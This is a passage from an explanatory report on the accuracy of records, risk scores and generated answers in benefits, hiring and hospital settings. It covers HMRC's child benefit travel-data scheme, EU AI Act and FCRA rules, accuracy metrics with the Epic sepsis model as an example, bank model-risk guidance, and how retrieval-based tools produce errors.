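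The 18% also doesn't measure how often decisions are wrong, because a misspelt street name probably has no effect on a claim, while a wrong figure for last month's pay may determine the outcome.

### Wrong matches

Agencies often assemble a file from several databases, using software that links records when details such as name, birth date and address are similar enough. A stricter matching rule makes the software less likely to combine different people's records, but more likely to miss records that belong to the same person, for example after someone marries and changes their name.

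Two records can match exactly on name and birth date and still belong to different people. Suppose 1,000 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. They form 499,500 pairs, so about 23 pairs will share a birth date. In a large country with many common names, matching on name and birth date alone will therefore link the records of a fair number of strangers, and each false link can add a whole set of wrong fields to a person's record.

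### Proxy labels

To train a scoring model, developers need a label for each past case, meaning the outcome the model should learn to predict. Often nobody recorded the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy. The standard example is using arrests as a proxy for crime.

Suppose 10% of residents in each of two districts commit an offence in a year, but police arrest one offender in five in the first district and two in five in the second. The arrest rates are then 2% and 4%. Even if every arrest record were accurate, a model trained on them would rate residents of the second district as twice as risky, and the rating would appear correct when tested against later arrests. If the police sent more patrols there because of the scores, the gap would widen in the next year's data.

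Data on overpayments have the same problem. An agency knows only about the overpayments its reviews found, so a model trained on them partly learns which claimants the agency used to suspect.

### Child benefit and the travel records

In August 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began comparing child benefit claims with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. Press reports describe data matching rather than a trained model, but a trained model would have had to use the same records.

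The records were a poor guide to who had left, because HMRC in effect treated a booking as a journey and a missing return record as emigration. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that the scheme treated short trips as permanent departures and affected families in Northern Ireland who had flown through Dublin. Presumably a parent who left from Belfast and returned through Dublin had a recorded departure but no recorded return. The data also included flights that people booked but did not take. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

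The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British government spending, has since examined the scheme. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before pausing to deal with the problems. By April 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,000 of the suspended claims (59%) were eligible, according to the NAO's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. Some of the other 41% may also have been eligible, since the figure counts only the claims HMRC had confirmed by then.

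The scheme nonetheless did well financially. The NAO's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports estimated gross savings of £60 million and a return of 14 to 1, compared with the minimum of 3 to 1 that the government usually expects. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants. The NAO observes that HMRC's performance metrics focused on compliance outcomes, and an organisation that judges a tool mainly by the money it saves has little reason to notice poor data. HMRC plans to resume the scheme. The NAO does not want it to give up on such methods, but says it must learn from the first attempt.

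### Article 10: regulating what the tool is built on

Lawmakers can place the duty of accuracy on whoever builds a tool, supplies a report or holds a record. The AI Act's main data rule applies to the builders of high-risk systems, whom it calls providers. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to train, validate and test a system on data that are relevant to its intended purpose and represent the people concerned well enough. The data must also be as complete and error-free as providers can make them. They must suit the setting where people will use the system, so a provider cannot assume that data from one country will be suitable for another.

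Providers must have suitable practices for managing the data as well. These cover where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what the provider assumes they measure. A provider that uses a proxy label such as arrests therefore has to state what it is supposed to represent. Providers must also look for gaps and biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when risk scores direct police patrols.

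Checking whether a tool makes more errors for one ethnic group requires knowing people's ethnicity, which data protection law treats as sensitive. Article 10 used to allow providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose where strictly necessary. The European Union's 2026 amendments moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, with the same safeguards.

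Article 10 does not cover the claimant's own file. The European Commission's *Article 26* does, by requiring the deployer of a high-risk system to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative", to the extent that the deployer controls them. It does not mention accuracy or whether the data are up to date. A court might call the pay record of someone with the same name irrelevant, but a mistyped income or an old address is hard to describe as irrelevant or unrepresentative, and it is unclear how "representative" applies to one person's file.

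It is also unclear how providers will meet such general standards. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU who work under these rules or the EU's data protection law. They found persistent gaps between legal principles and engineering work, unclear responsibilities between legal and technical teams, and a habit of fixing data quality when an audit approached. The sample was small and recruited largely through professional contacts, and the interviews predate the high-risk rules taking effect. Still, the rules set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and neither does the ISO/IEC standard.

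### The Fair Credit Reporting Act: regulating the supplier

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates companies that supply reports about people for decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. It requires these "consumer reporting agencies" to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Because the duty concerns procedures, an error is not in itself a breach, but carelessly matching people to records can be. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which reached the Supreme Court in 2021, a credit bureau had put terrorist-list alerts on the reports of people who merely shared a first and last name with someone on the list. A jury found that its procedures were not reasonable.

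The law also gives people a way to find and dispute errors. A person can see their file and dispute an entry. The agency must then investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and remove whatever it cannot verify. An employer who intends to reject someone because of a report must first give them a copy.

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 concerns whether these rules apply to AI scores for job applicants. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose hiring platform many large employers use. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) describes their claim that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success", and that these scores and the dossiers behind them are consumer reports. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers and that employers discarded low-ranked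 candidates before anyone looked at them. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports their complaint that applicants had no opportunity to correct mistakes. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) notes that they do not claim the algorithm is biased.

Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) reports that Eightfold denies scraping social media. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants provide. Much may therefore depend on where the data came from. Eightfold looks like a supplier of office software if it only sorts the CVs that an employer receives,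 but more like a background-check company if it adds information from elsewhere.

The legal signals are mixed. Built In notes that in 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a position favouring the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case on background dossiers and algorithmic hiring scores, but the bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025. The case is now in the federal court for the Northern District of California, which in 2015 dismissed a claim that LinkedIn's tool for finding an applicant's former colleagues broke the FCRA (Hadley, 2015, *LinkedIn Reference Searches Do Not Violate the FCRA, Says a Federal Court*). On 1 October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the Eightfold case as testing the question, and no ruling on the motion to dismiss appears to have come out since.

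Even if the plaintiffs win, an applicant who can show that a listed employer is wrong would find it much harder to show that a score of 2 out of 5 is wrong as a forecast of success in a job they never got. The right to dispute would probably help most with correcting the facts behind the score.

### The GDPR and the Information Quality Act

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date, whether or not it uses AI. It must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and have incomplete data completed, normally within a month. The organisation must also pass corrections on to those who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

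So the GDPR covers the mistyped income that Article 26 seems to miss, as well as tools exempt from the high-risk rules. Its weakness is that data gets copied to other places. Wang and Groth cite research showing that deletions don't reliably reach a machine-learning system's caches, old training sets and derived features, which are values calculated from other data. The same is presumably true of corrections. An agency might fix a claimant's pay record but leave in place an "unstable income" marker that its software calculated from the old record.

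The US Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, required the White House budget office to issue guidelines for the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information that federal agencies disseminate, which the guidelines define as distributing it to the public. Affected people can ask an agency to correct such information. If the Social Security Administration published an error rate for IMAGEN, its tool for searching medical records, a critic could ask it to correct the figure, but a claimant could not use the Act to correct the medical record itself. The claimant would need the Privacy Act of 1974, which gives citizens and permanent residents the right to request changes to federal records about them.

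The guidelines ask agencies to be open about the data and methods behind influential information, so that qualified outsiders can reproduce the results. The other laws mostly don't ask for this. If agencies did it for a scoring tool, outsiders could look for a bad proxy, which no individual claimant could find in their own file. However, a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the Act gives members of the public no legally enforceable right to correct information.

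### Correction without knowledge

A right to correct a record is of little use to someone who does not know that the record affected a decision about them. The families in the child benefit case found out because their payments stopped and HMRC wrote to them. Many got their benefit back, though only after going without it. But a job applicant with a low score may hear nothing, and a claimant whose case has gone to a slow review may assume a backlog caused the delay.

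The FCRA deals with this by requiring notices, but only if the score counts as a consumer report, which Eightfold disputes. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people how they use their data, but a general privacy notice given when someone applies will not identify the pay record that raised their score two months later. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will also require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists a decision about them. This is an improvement, but it does not cover exempt tools, which may include the two-page summary, and it does not require the agency to say which records the tool read.

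Defenders of correction rights can reply that not everyone has to use them. One well-informed claimant may expose a fault that affects thousands, and the agency can then fix it for all of them. The child benefit case gives this some support, since HMRC paused the scheme once problems emerged. But an agency that estimates its error rate by counting disputes will probably get it wrong. People complain about errors that cost them money and seldom about those in their favour, and claimants with little time or poor English are less likely to complain at all.

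People who never find out about an error can't ask for it to be corrected, so duties that apply without a request protect them better. The GDPR's accuracy principle and the FCRA's requirement of reasonable procedures are two such duties, and an agency can act on them by checking a random sample of records against their sources before it starts using a tool. In the child benefit case, telephoning a few hundred of the flagged families first would very likely have revealed that many had never left the country. Such checks can also find some faults in the data used to build a tool, which correction rights do almost nothing to address. For example, a model that learned from salaried employees may misjudge a freelancer even when the freelancer's file contains no errors.

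## The accuracy of scores and alerts

A scoring tool can be wrong even when every record it reads is right, because two claims that look the same on file can turn out differently. Suppose the benefits agency runs its overpayment score on 10,000 claims, 200 of which are overpaid. The software raises an alert when a claim's score passes a cut-off. The provider advertises an accuracy of 90%, which is about right, since the tool sorts 8,980 of the claims correctly. But a tool that never raised an alert would find none of the overpayments and still sort 9,800 claims correctly, an accuracy of 98%.

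### What an alert is worth

A missed overpayment and a needless alert lower overall accuracy by the same amount. To measure these mistakes separately, testers count claims by whether the tool raised an alert and whether there was an overpayment.

| | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

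Sensitivity is the share of overpaid claims that raise an alert, and specificity is the share of correctly paid claims that don't. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Write TP for correct alerts (true positives), FP for needless ones (false positives), FN for missed overpayments (false negatives) and TN for correctly paid claims without an alert (true negatives). Then

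sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 160 / 200 = 80%

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 8,820 / 9,800 = 90%

positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP) = 160 / 1,140 ≈ 14%.

So about six in seven alerts concern someone whom the agency paid correctly. The reason is the base rate, the share of all claims that are overpaid. Correctly paid claims outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1, so a tenth of the first group is far larger than four-fifths of the second. With *b* for the base rate,

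positive predictive value = sensitivity × *b* / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

The same tool would have a positive predictive value of 47% in an office where 10% of claims are overpaid, but under 4% in one where 0.5% are. One office's positive predictive value is therefore of little use to another unless their base rates are similar.

An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful. Staff who review the 1,140 flagged claims would find 160 overpayments, compared with about 23 if they reviewed the same number at random.

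### Moving the cut-off

The agency can reduce one kind of error by moving the cut-off, but this increases the other. These invented but plausible figures show the effect on the same 10,000 claims.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts | Correct alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 98% | 296 | 100 | 34% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 1,140 | 160 | 14% |
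| Low | 95% | 70% | 3,130 | 190 | 6% |

The middle cut-off finds 60 more overpayments than the high one but raises 784 more needless alerts. The agency that counts a missed overpayment as four times as bad as a needless review should choose the high cut-off, even though it misses half the overpayments. The 100 overpayments it finds there count as much as 400 needless reviews, and it carries out only 196. At the middle cut-off, its 160 finds count as much as 640 needless reviews, but it carries out 980, so it would do better to review nobody.

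Researchers mostly use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, to compare models without choosing a cut-off. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, define it as the probability that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, it is convenient for comparing hospitals or offices, but it cannot show how many alerts will be false.

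### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration matters when someone uses the score itself and not only the ranking. A tool is well calibrated if, among the claims it scores at 30%, about 30% turn out to be overpaid. A tool can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. If a programmer halved all of a well-calibrated tool's scores, the order of the claims and the AUROC would stay the same, but the scores would be too low, and an agency that reviews every claim above 20% would skip many it meant to review.

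The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one figure. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *N* is the number of claims, *pᵢ* is the forecast probability for claim *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that claim was overpaid and 0 if not. Lower is better. A claim scored at 30% adds 0.49 to the sum if it was overpaid and 0.09 if it wasn't.

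Brier scores look misleadingly good when outcomes are rare. If the outcome occurs in 2% of claims, a forecast that gives every claim a 2% chance scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which seems excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between claims. Testers therefore compare a tool's score with that baseline. A tool that scores 0.0147 has a quarter less error than the baseline.

### Why error rates differ between groups

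A single cut-off can produce very different error rates in different groups. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis. With the same cut-off for all patients, the model detected 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69. It also raised false alerts for under 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older patients without it. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so their scores were generally higher and more of them exceeded the cut-off, whether or not they had sepsis. The model was also worse at ranking older patients by risk.

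A tool can be equally sensitive in two groups, and its alerts equally reliable, yet it can still wrongly flag a larger share of people in one of them. Suppose 1% of claims in one district are overpaid and 4% in another, and the tool has the same sensitivity (80%) and positive predictive value (14%) in both. It then flags about 5% of correctly paid claimants in the first district and about 20% in the second. The agency could set separate cut-offs to bring those rates closer, but then its alerts would no longer be equally reliable in both districts, and it would treat two people with the same score differently. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all these measures at once, so somebody has to choose which matters most, and the overall accuracy figure does not show which was chosen.

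### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented gap between a provider's figures and those of outside testers concerns Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic records software to hospitals. In 2018 Epic released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. External validation means testing a model on patients from elsewhere. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

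Epic's sepsis model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics, so it added little to what staff had noticed themselves.

Much of the gap came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that the developers had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. They had also dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model was thus trained partly to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition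 and left out scores from after clinicians had intervened. In Singh's view, Epic had measured something different and less useful to hospitals and patients, though he did not accuse it of a faulty analysis.

Later tests elsewhere produced results similar to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. They also found that Epic's index of patient deterioration scored 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in the company's own, so Epic did not always overstate its results. In a statement reported by the journalist Vaidya, Epic said that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients.

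That second sepsis model came out in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems that had each tuned the newer model to local data. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%, roughly double that of the first model on the same patients.

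The results from the four sites also show how the base rate affects the share of alerts that are correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model ranked patients best, specificity was 96% and 20% of alerts were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, specificity was only 88%, but 26% of alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

These figures count each patient once, but a nurse receives alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the results both ways for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Counting by patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct. They argue that this method overstates the model's accuracy because it selects scores using the time sepsis began,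 which nobody at the bedside knows. Patients without sepsis also usually left within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alert.

They then checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, timely alert. This is awkward for hospitals because Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts.

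The Boston figure of 0.62 probably understates the model's accuracy at a hospital that has tuned it, which the Boston hospitals had not. At the four sites that had, Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon, but staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within twelve hours. The second model is clearly better than the first, but most of its alerts are still false, and neither study was designed to test whether it saves lives.

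### What declaring an accuracy level guarantees

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must also state each system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Like the other high-risk rules, these requirements start in December 2027 for benefit decisions.

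The AI Act sets no minimum level of accuracy and does not define the term. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that accuracy there means more than the share of correct predictions and is closer to how well a system achieves its intended purpose, and that the choice of metrics remains open. The preamble ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and the state of the art, and urges providers to avoid misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

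Technical standards should eventually supply the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The standard on accuracy and robustness is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists it for January 2027.

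Until then a provider has a lot of freedom in what it declares. The overpayment tool's provider could truthfully declare 90% accuracy, 80% sensitivity or an AUROC. The agency could not work out from any of these figures alone that six in seven alerts are wrong, because that depends on its own claims. A declared level also does not guarantee that the labels were sound. Epic's original range of 0.76 to 0.83 was correct by Epic's definition of sepsis, and a rule requiring Epic to print it in the instructions would not by itself have revealed the problem with that definition.

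An overall accuracy figure is also a poor guide to whether a model is right about any one claimant. Two models with the same declared accuracy can each be wrong on 1,020 of the 10,000 claims without making the same mistakes. If none of their errors coincided, they would disagree on 2,040 claims, and whether a claimant faced a review could depend on which model the agency bought. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

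Declaring a level of accuracy is still useful because it gives the buyer a figure to test against. If a tool does much worse in use than its instructions state, the provider can be asked to explain why. It would be more useful to require providers to declare sensitivity and specificity at the recommended cut-off, along with the base rate and the definition of the outcome. Before signing a contract, an agency could then estimate how many false alerts to expect.

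### Drift and local testing

A tool that passed its tests can get worse without anyone changing it. This drift may occur because more claimants start doing freelance work of a kind that was rare in the training data. A new income limit may also change what counts as an overpayment, making old patterns unreliable. The base rate may change too. If better guidance for claimants halved the share of overpaid claims to 1%, the tool's positive predictive value would fall from 14% to about 7%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

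Drift is hard to spot quickly when the outcome takes time to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. A benefits agency whose reviews take months could track the weekly share of claims that raise an alert. A sudden change would be a reason to check the tool's accuracy, though it would not prove that the tool had become less accurate.

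Differences between places can matter as much as differences over time. In the four-site sepsis study, catching 60% of cases required a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

Part of the reason may be the amount of work involved. Reviewing about 500 alerts is enough to estimate the overpayment tool's positive predictive value to within three percentage points. Estimating sensitivity takes much more work, because someone has to look for overpayments among the claims that raised no alert, where they are very rare. A sample of 500 such claims would contain only about two overpayments. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five points, the agency needs roughly 250 overpaid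 claims, which means thoroughly reviewing more than 12,000 randomly chosen claims. It could reduce the work by sampling more heavily among claims just below the cut-off. Many agencies will presumably measure only how often alerts are right and never learn what share of overpayments the tool misses.

### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

When people act on an alert, they can change the outcome it predicted, so the recorded outcomes no longer show plainly whether the tool was right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would have become infected, and the drugs protect 18 of them. The records then show two infections among 100 alerts, so a good model looks like a bad one, and it looks worse the more infections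 the drugs prevent.

Alerts can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. The four-site study counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a nurse to order both may help turn a doubtful case into a recorded one, which then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch to the new model, which suggests that the effect was small. The Boston hospitals avoided the problem by running the model without showing staff its scores.

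The distortion is worst where the tool determines who is examined. If the agency reviews only the claims with alerts, it finds 160 overpayments and misses the other 40. Every overpayment in its records will have raised an alert, so the tool's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. If the provider then retrains the model on those records, the new version will learn to overlook the same claims. Article 15 requires providers to address such feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, so it does not cover the misleading records that result from using a fixed model.

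One remedy is to withhold the tool's output for some people at random and see what happens to them. In a hospital where staff rely on the tool, this raises an ethical problem because a patient might suffer for lack of a warning. A benefits agency can more easily keep the alerts and also review a small random sample of the claims that the tool didn't flag. Some correctly paid claimants would go through a needless review, but far fewer than the 980 already reviewed because of false alerts.

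### How banks manage model risk

Banks have dealt with these problems for longer than most organizations because a faulty credit model can lose them a lot of money. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on what they called model risk. It is commonly known as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's compliance blog, describes it as the de facto standard for insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies too.

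The routine begins with an inventory in which the bank lists its models, including those still in development, and records each one's purpose, owner, inputs and known limits. If the benefits agency did the same, the entry for its overpayment score would give the score's purpose as selecting claims for review. A caseworker who used the score to judge whether a claimant was honest about a back injury would be using it outside its recorded purpose.

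People who neither built the model nor depend on its approval then validate it. They check whether its theory makes sense, the data suit the purpose and the tests support the conclusions, and they examine models the bank bought as well as those it built. SR 11-7 called this critical approach "effective challenge". The reviewers need enough expertise to find the weaknesses and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A validator of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, might have asked why the onset of the illness coincided with the order for antibiotics.

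After the model goes into use, the bank compares the model's forecasts with what happened, which the guidance called outcomes analysis. For a credit score, the bank checks whether about 5% of borrowers with a predicted 5% chance of default did default. Credit models have their own feedback problem, because the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Finally, the bank sets limits on how staff may use a model, based on the results of these checks. It might bar them from using a score built on data about salaried borrowers to make decisions about self-employed people, or require a safety margin until more results are available.

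On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with shorter, less prescriptive principles. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) describes them as a risk-based approach tailored to each bank. The main elements of SR 11-7 remain. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text still covers testing, validation, outcomes analysis and governance, and the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions independent challenge and the oversight of vendors.

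The scope is narrower, however. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies also withdrew older documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

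The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. KPMG (2026) adds that criticism can still follow where poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaks another law. There is a reasonable case for the lighter approach, since a small bank with two simple models hardly needs a validation department. The OCC had already needed to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The case for excluding the newest tools because they change quickly is weaker, since rapid change is a reason to test them more often. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

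Canada is going in the other direction. Its financial supervisor's revised guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and explicitly counts AI and machine learning methods as models. Federally regulated banks and insurers must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, have it independently reviewed, and monitor it until they retire it. In July, Friesen (2026) noted in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that these firms had less than a year left to prepare.

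### Human review as a safeguard

Some regulators doubt that having a person check each output can replace this routine. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that in May officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned human review as a way to manage generative AI. They considered oversight of individual outputs inadequate and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process that uses the technology, as firms would for any process that predates it.

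Human oversight is difficult partly because of the volume and speed of automated work. At a February meeting, members of a group that advises the Bank of England noted that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained as firms adopt AI agents, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In June, the FSB opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers whose firms adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

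The officials were talking about generative AI, but scores have a similar weakness. A caseworker who opens a claim because of an alert may discover that the pay record belongs to someone else, an error that an analysis of outcomes would not catch in time to help that claimant. But the caseworker cannot tell from one claim that the tool's alerts were right 14% of the time last year, or that the rate has since fallen to 7%. The 40 overpaid claims without an alert may never reach a reviewer. To find those errors, the agency has to make someone responsible for counting results across thousands of claims, including those without an alert.

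## The accuracy of generated answers and summaries

A generated answer is harder to check for accuracy than a risk score, because it may contain a dozen statements, some true and some false, and may leave out something the reader needed. The best-known fault is hallucination, where a language model generates a false or unsupported statement as if it were fact. An answer can also mislead a caseworker even when every sentence in it matches a source.

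### From question to cited answer

A language model can answer using only what it learned in training. Tools for professionals often search a set of documents first and give the model the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For example, the benefits caseworker might ask such a tool whether the rulebook treats someone who cannot sit for more than twenty minutes as unfit for desk work.

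The software first turns the question into a search query, often in shorter or different words. If the query omits "twenty minutes", the later steps will answer a different question. A mistake in the original question can also lead to a wrong answer. If the caseworker asks about a March amendment that was never made, the tool may find something else from March and describe it as an amendment.

The next step is retrieval. The software has already split the rulebook into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and converted each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the query the same way and looks for the closest passages. Many tools also run a keyword search. A passage close in meaning to the query may still be irrelevant or out of date. A repealed rule and its replacement may differ by one word, so their numbers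 will be nearly identical, and the software needs a date on each passage to identify the rule in force.

The software then ranks the candidates and gives the model only the best few. If it supplies five passages, the model doesn't receive an exception ranked sixth. Such omissions are most likely when a question depends on several rules. If a full answer needs three passages and the software has a 90% chance of supplying each, independently of the others, the model receives all three only 73% of the time.

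The model now writes an answer from these passages and what it learned in training. It may miss an "unless" clause, merge two rules, or fill a gap with another country's rule from its training data. The tool adds citations either as the model writes or afterwards, by matching sentences to passages. Either way, it can cite a real page that does not support the sentence.

A model can summarize a single file without searching it first if it can read the whole file at once. But it still has to choose what to include, and readers get no list of the passages it left out.

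### Different errors need different checks

An *invented fact* has no basis in the sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a common distinction between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. If a summary wrongly gives the claimant's sitting tolerance as two hours, the caseworker can find the error by checking the file, but finding an invented rule requires looking beyond it.

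An *omission* leaves the reader no sentence to check. With an *outdated source*, following the citation seems to confirm the answer, because the cited page contains the rule even though the rule no longer applies. An *unsupported citation* can point to a real page, so the caseworker can't just confirm that the page exists, and someone has to read it to see whether it supports the sentence.

Testers therefore have to check for both inventions and omissions. To find inventions, they look in the file for support for each statement in the summary. To find omissions, they read the file, list the material facts and look for each one in the summary. A summary of the claimant's 140-page file might make 40 statements, of which the file supports 39, and include 22 of the file's 25 material facts. Its statements would be 97.5% accurate, but it would be only 88% complete. Checking the statements takes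 much less work, because nobody has to decide which facts in the file are material. A provider that did only this check could advertise 97.5% accuracy without having looked for missing facts.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked an open model called DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

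Kalai and colleagues trace errors such as wrong birthdays partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Their proof uses a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, which are sorted using the model's own probabilities. Apart from some correction terms that are usually small, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate on this test. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones. It could avoid this by always replying "I don't know", but then it would have failed to learn the language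 it was trained on.

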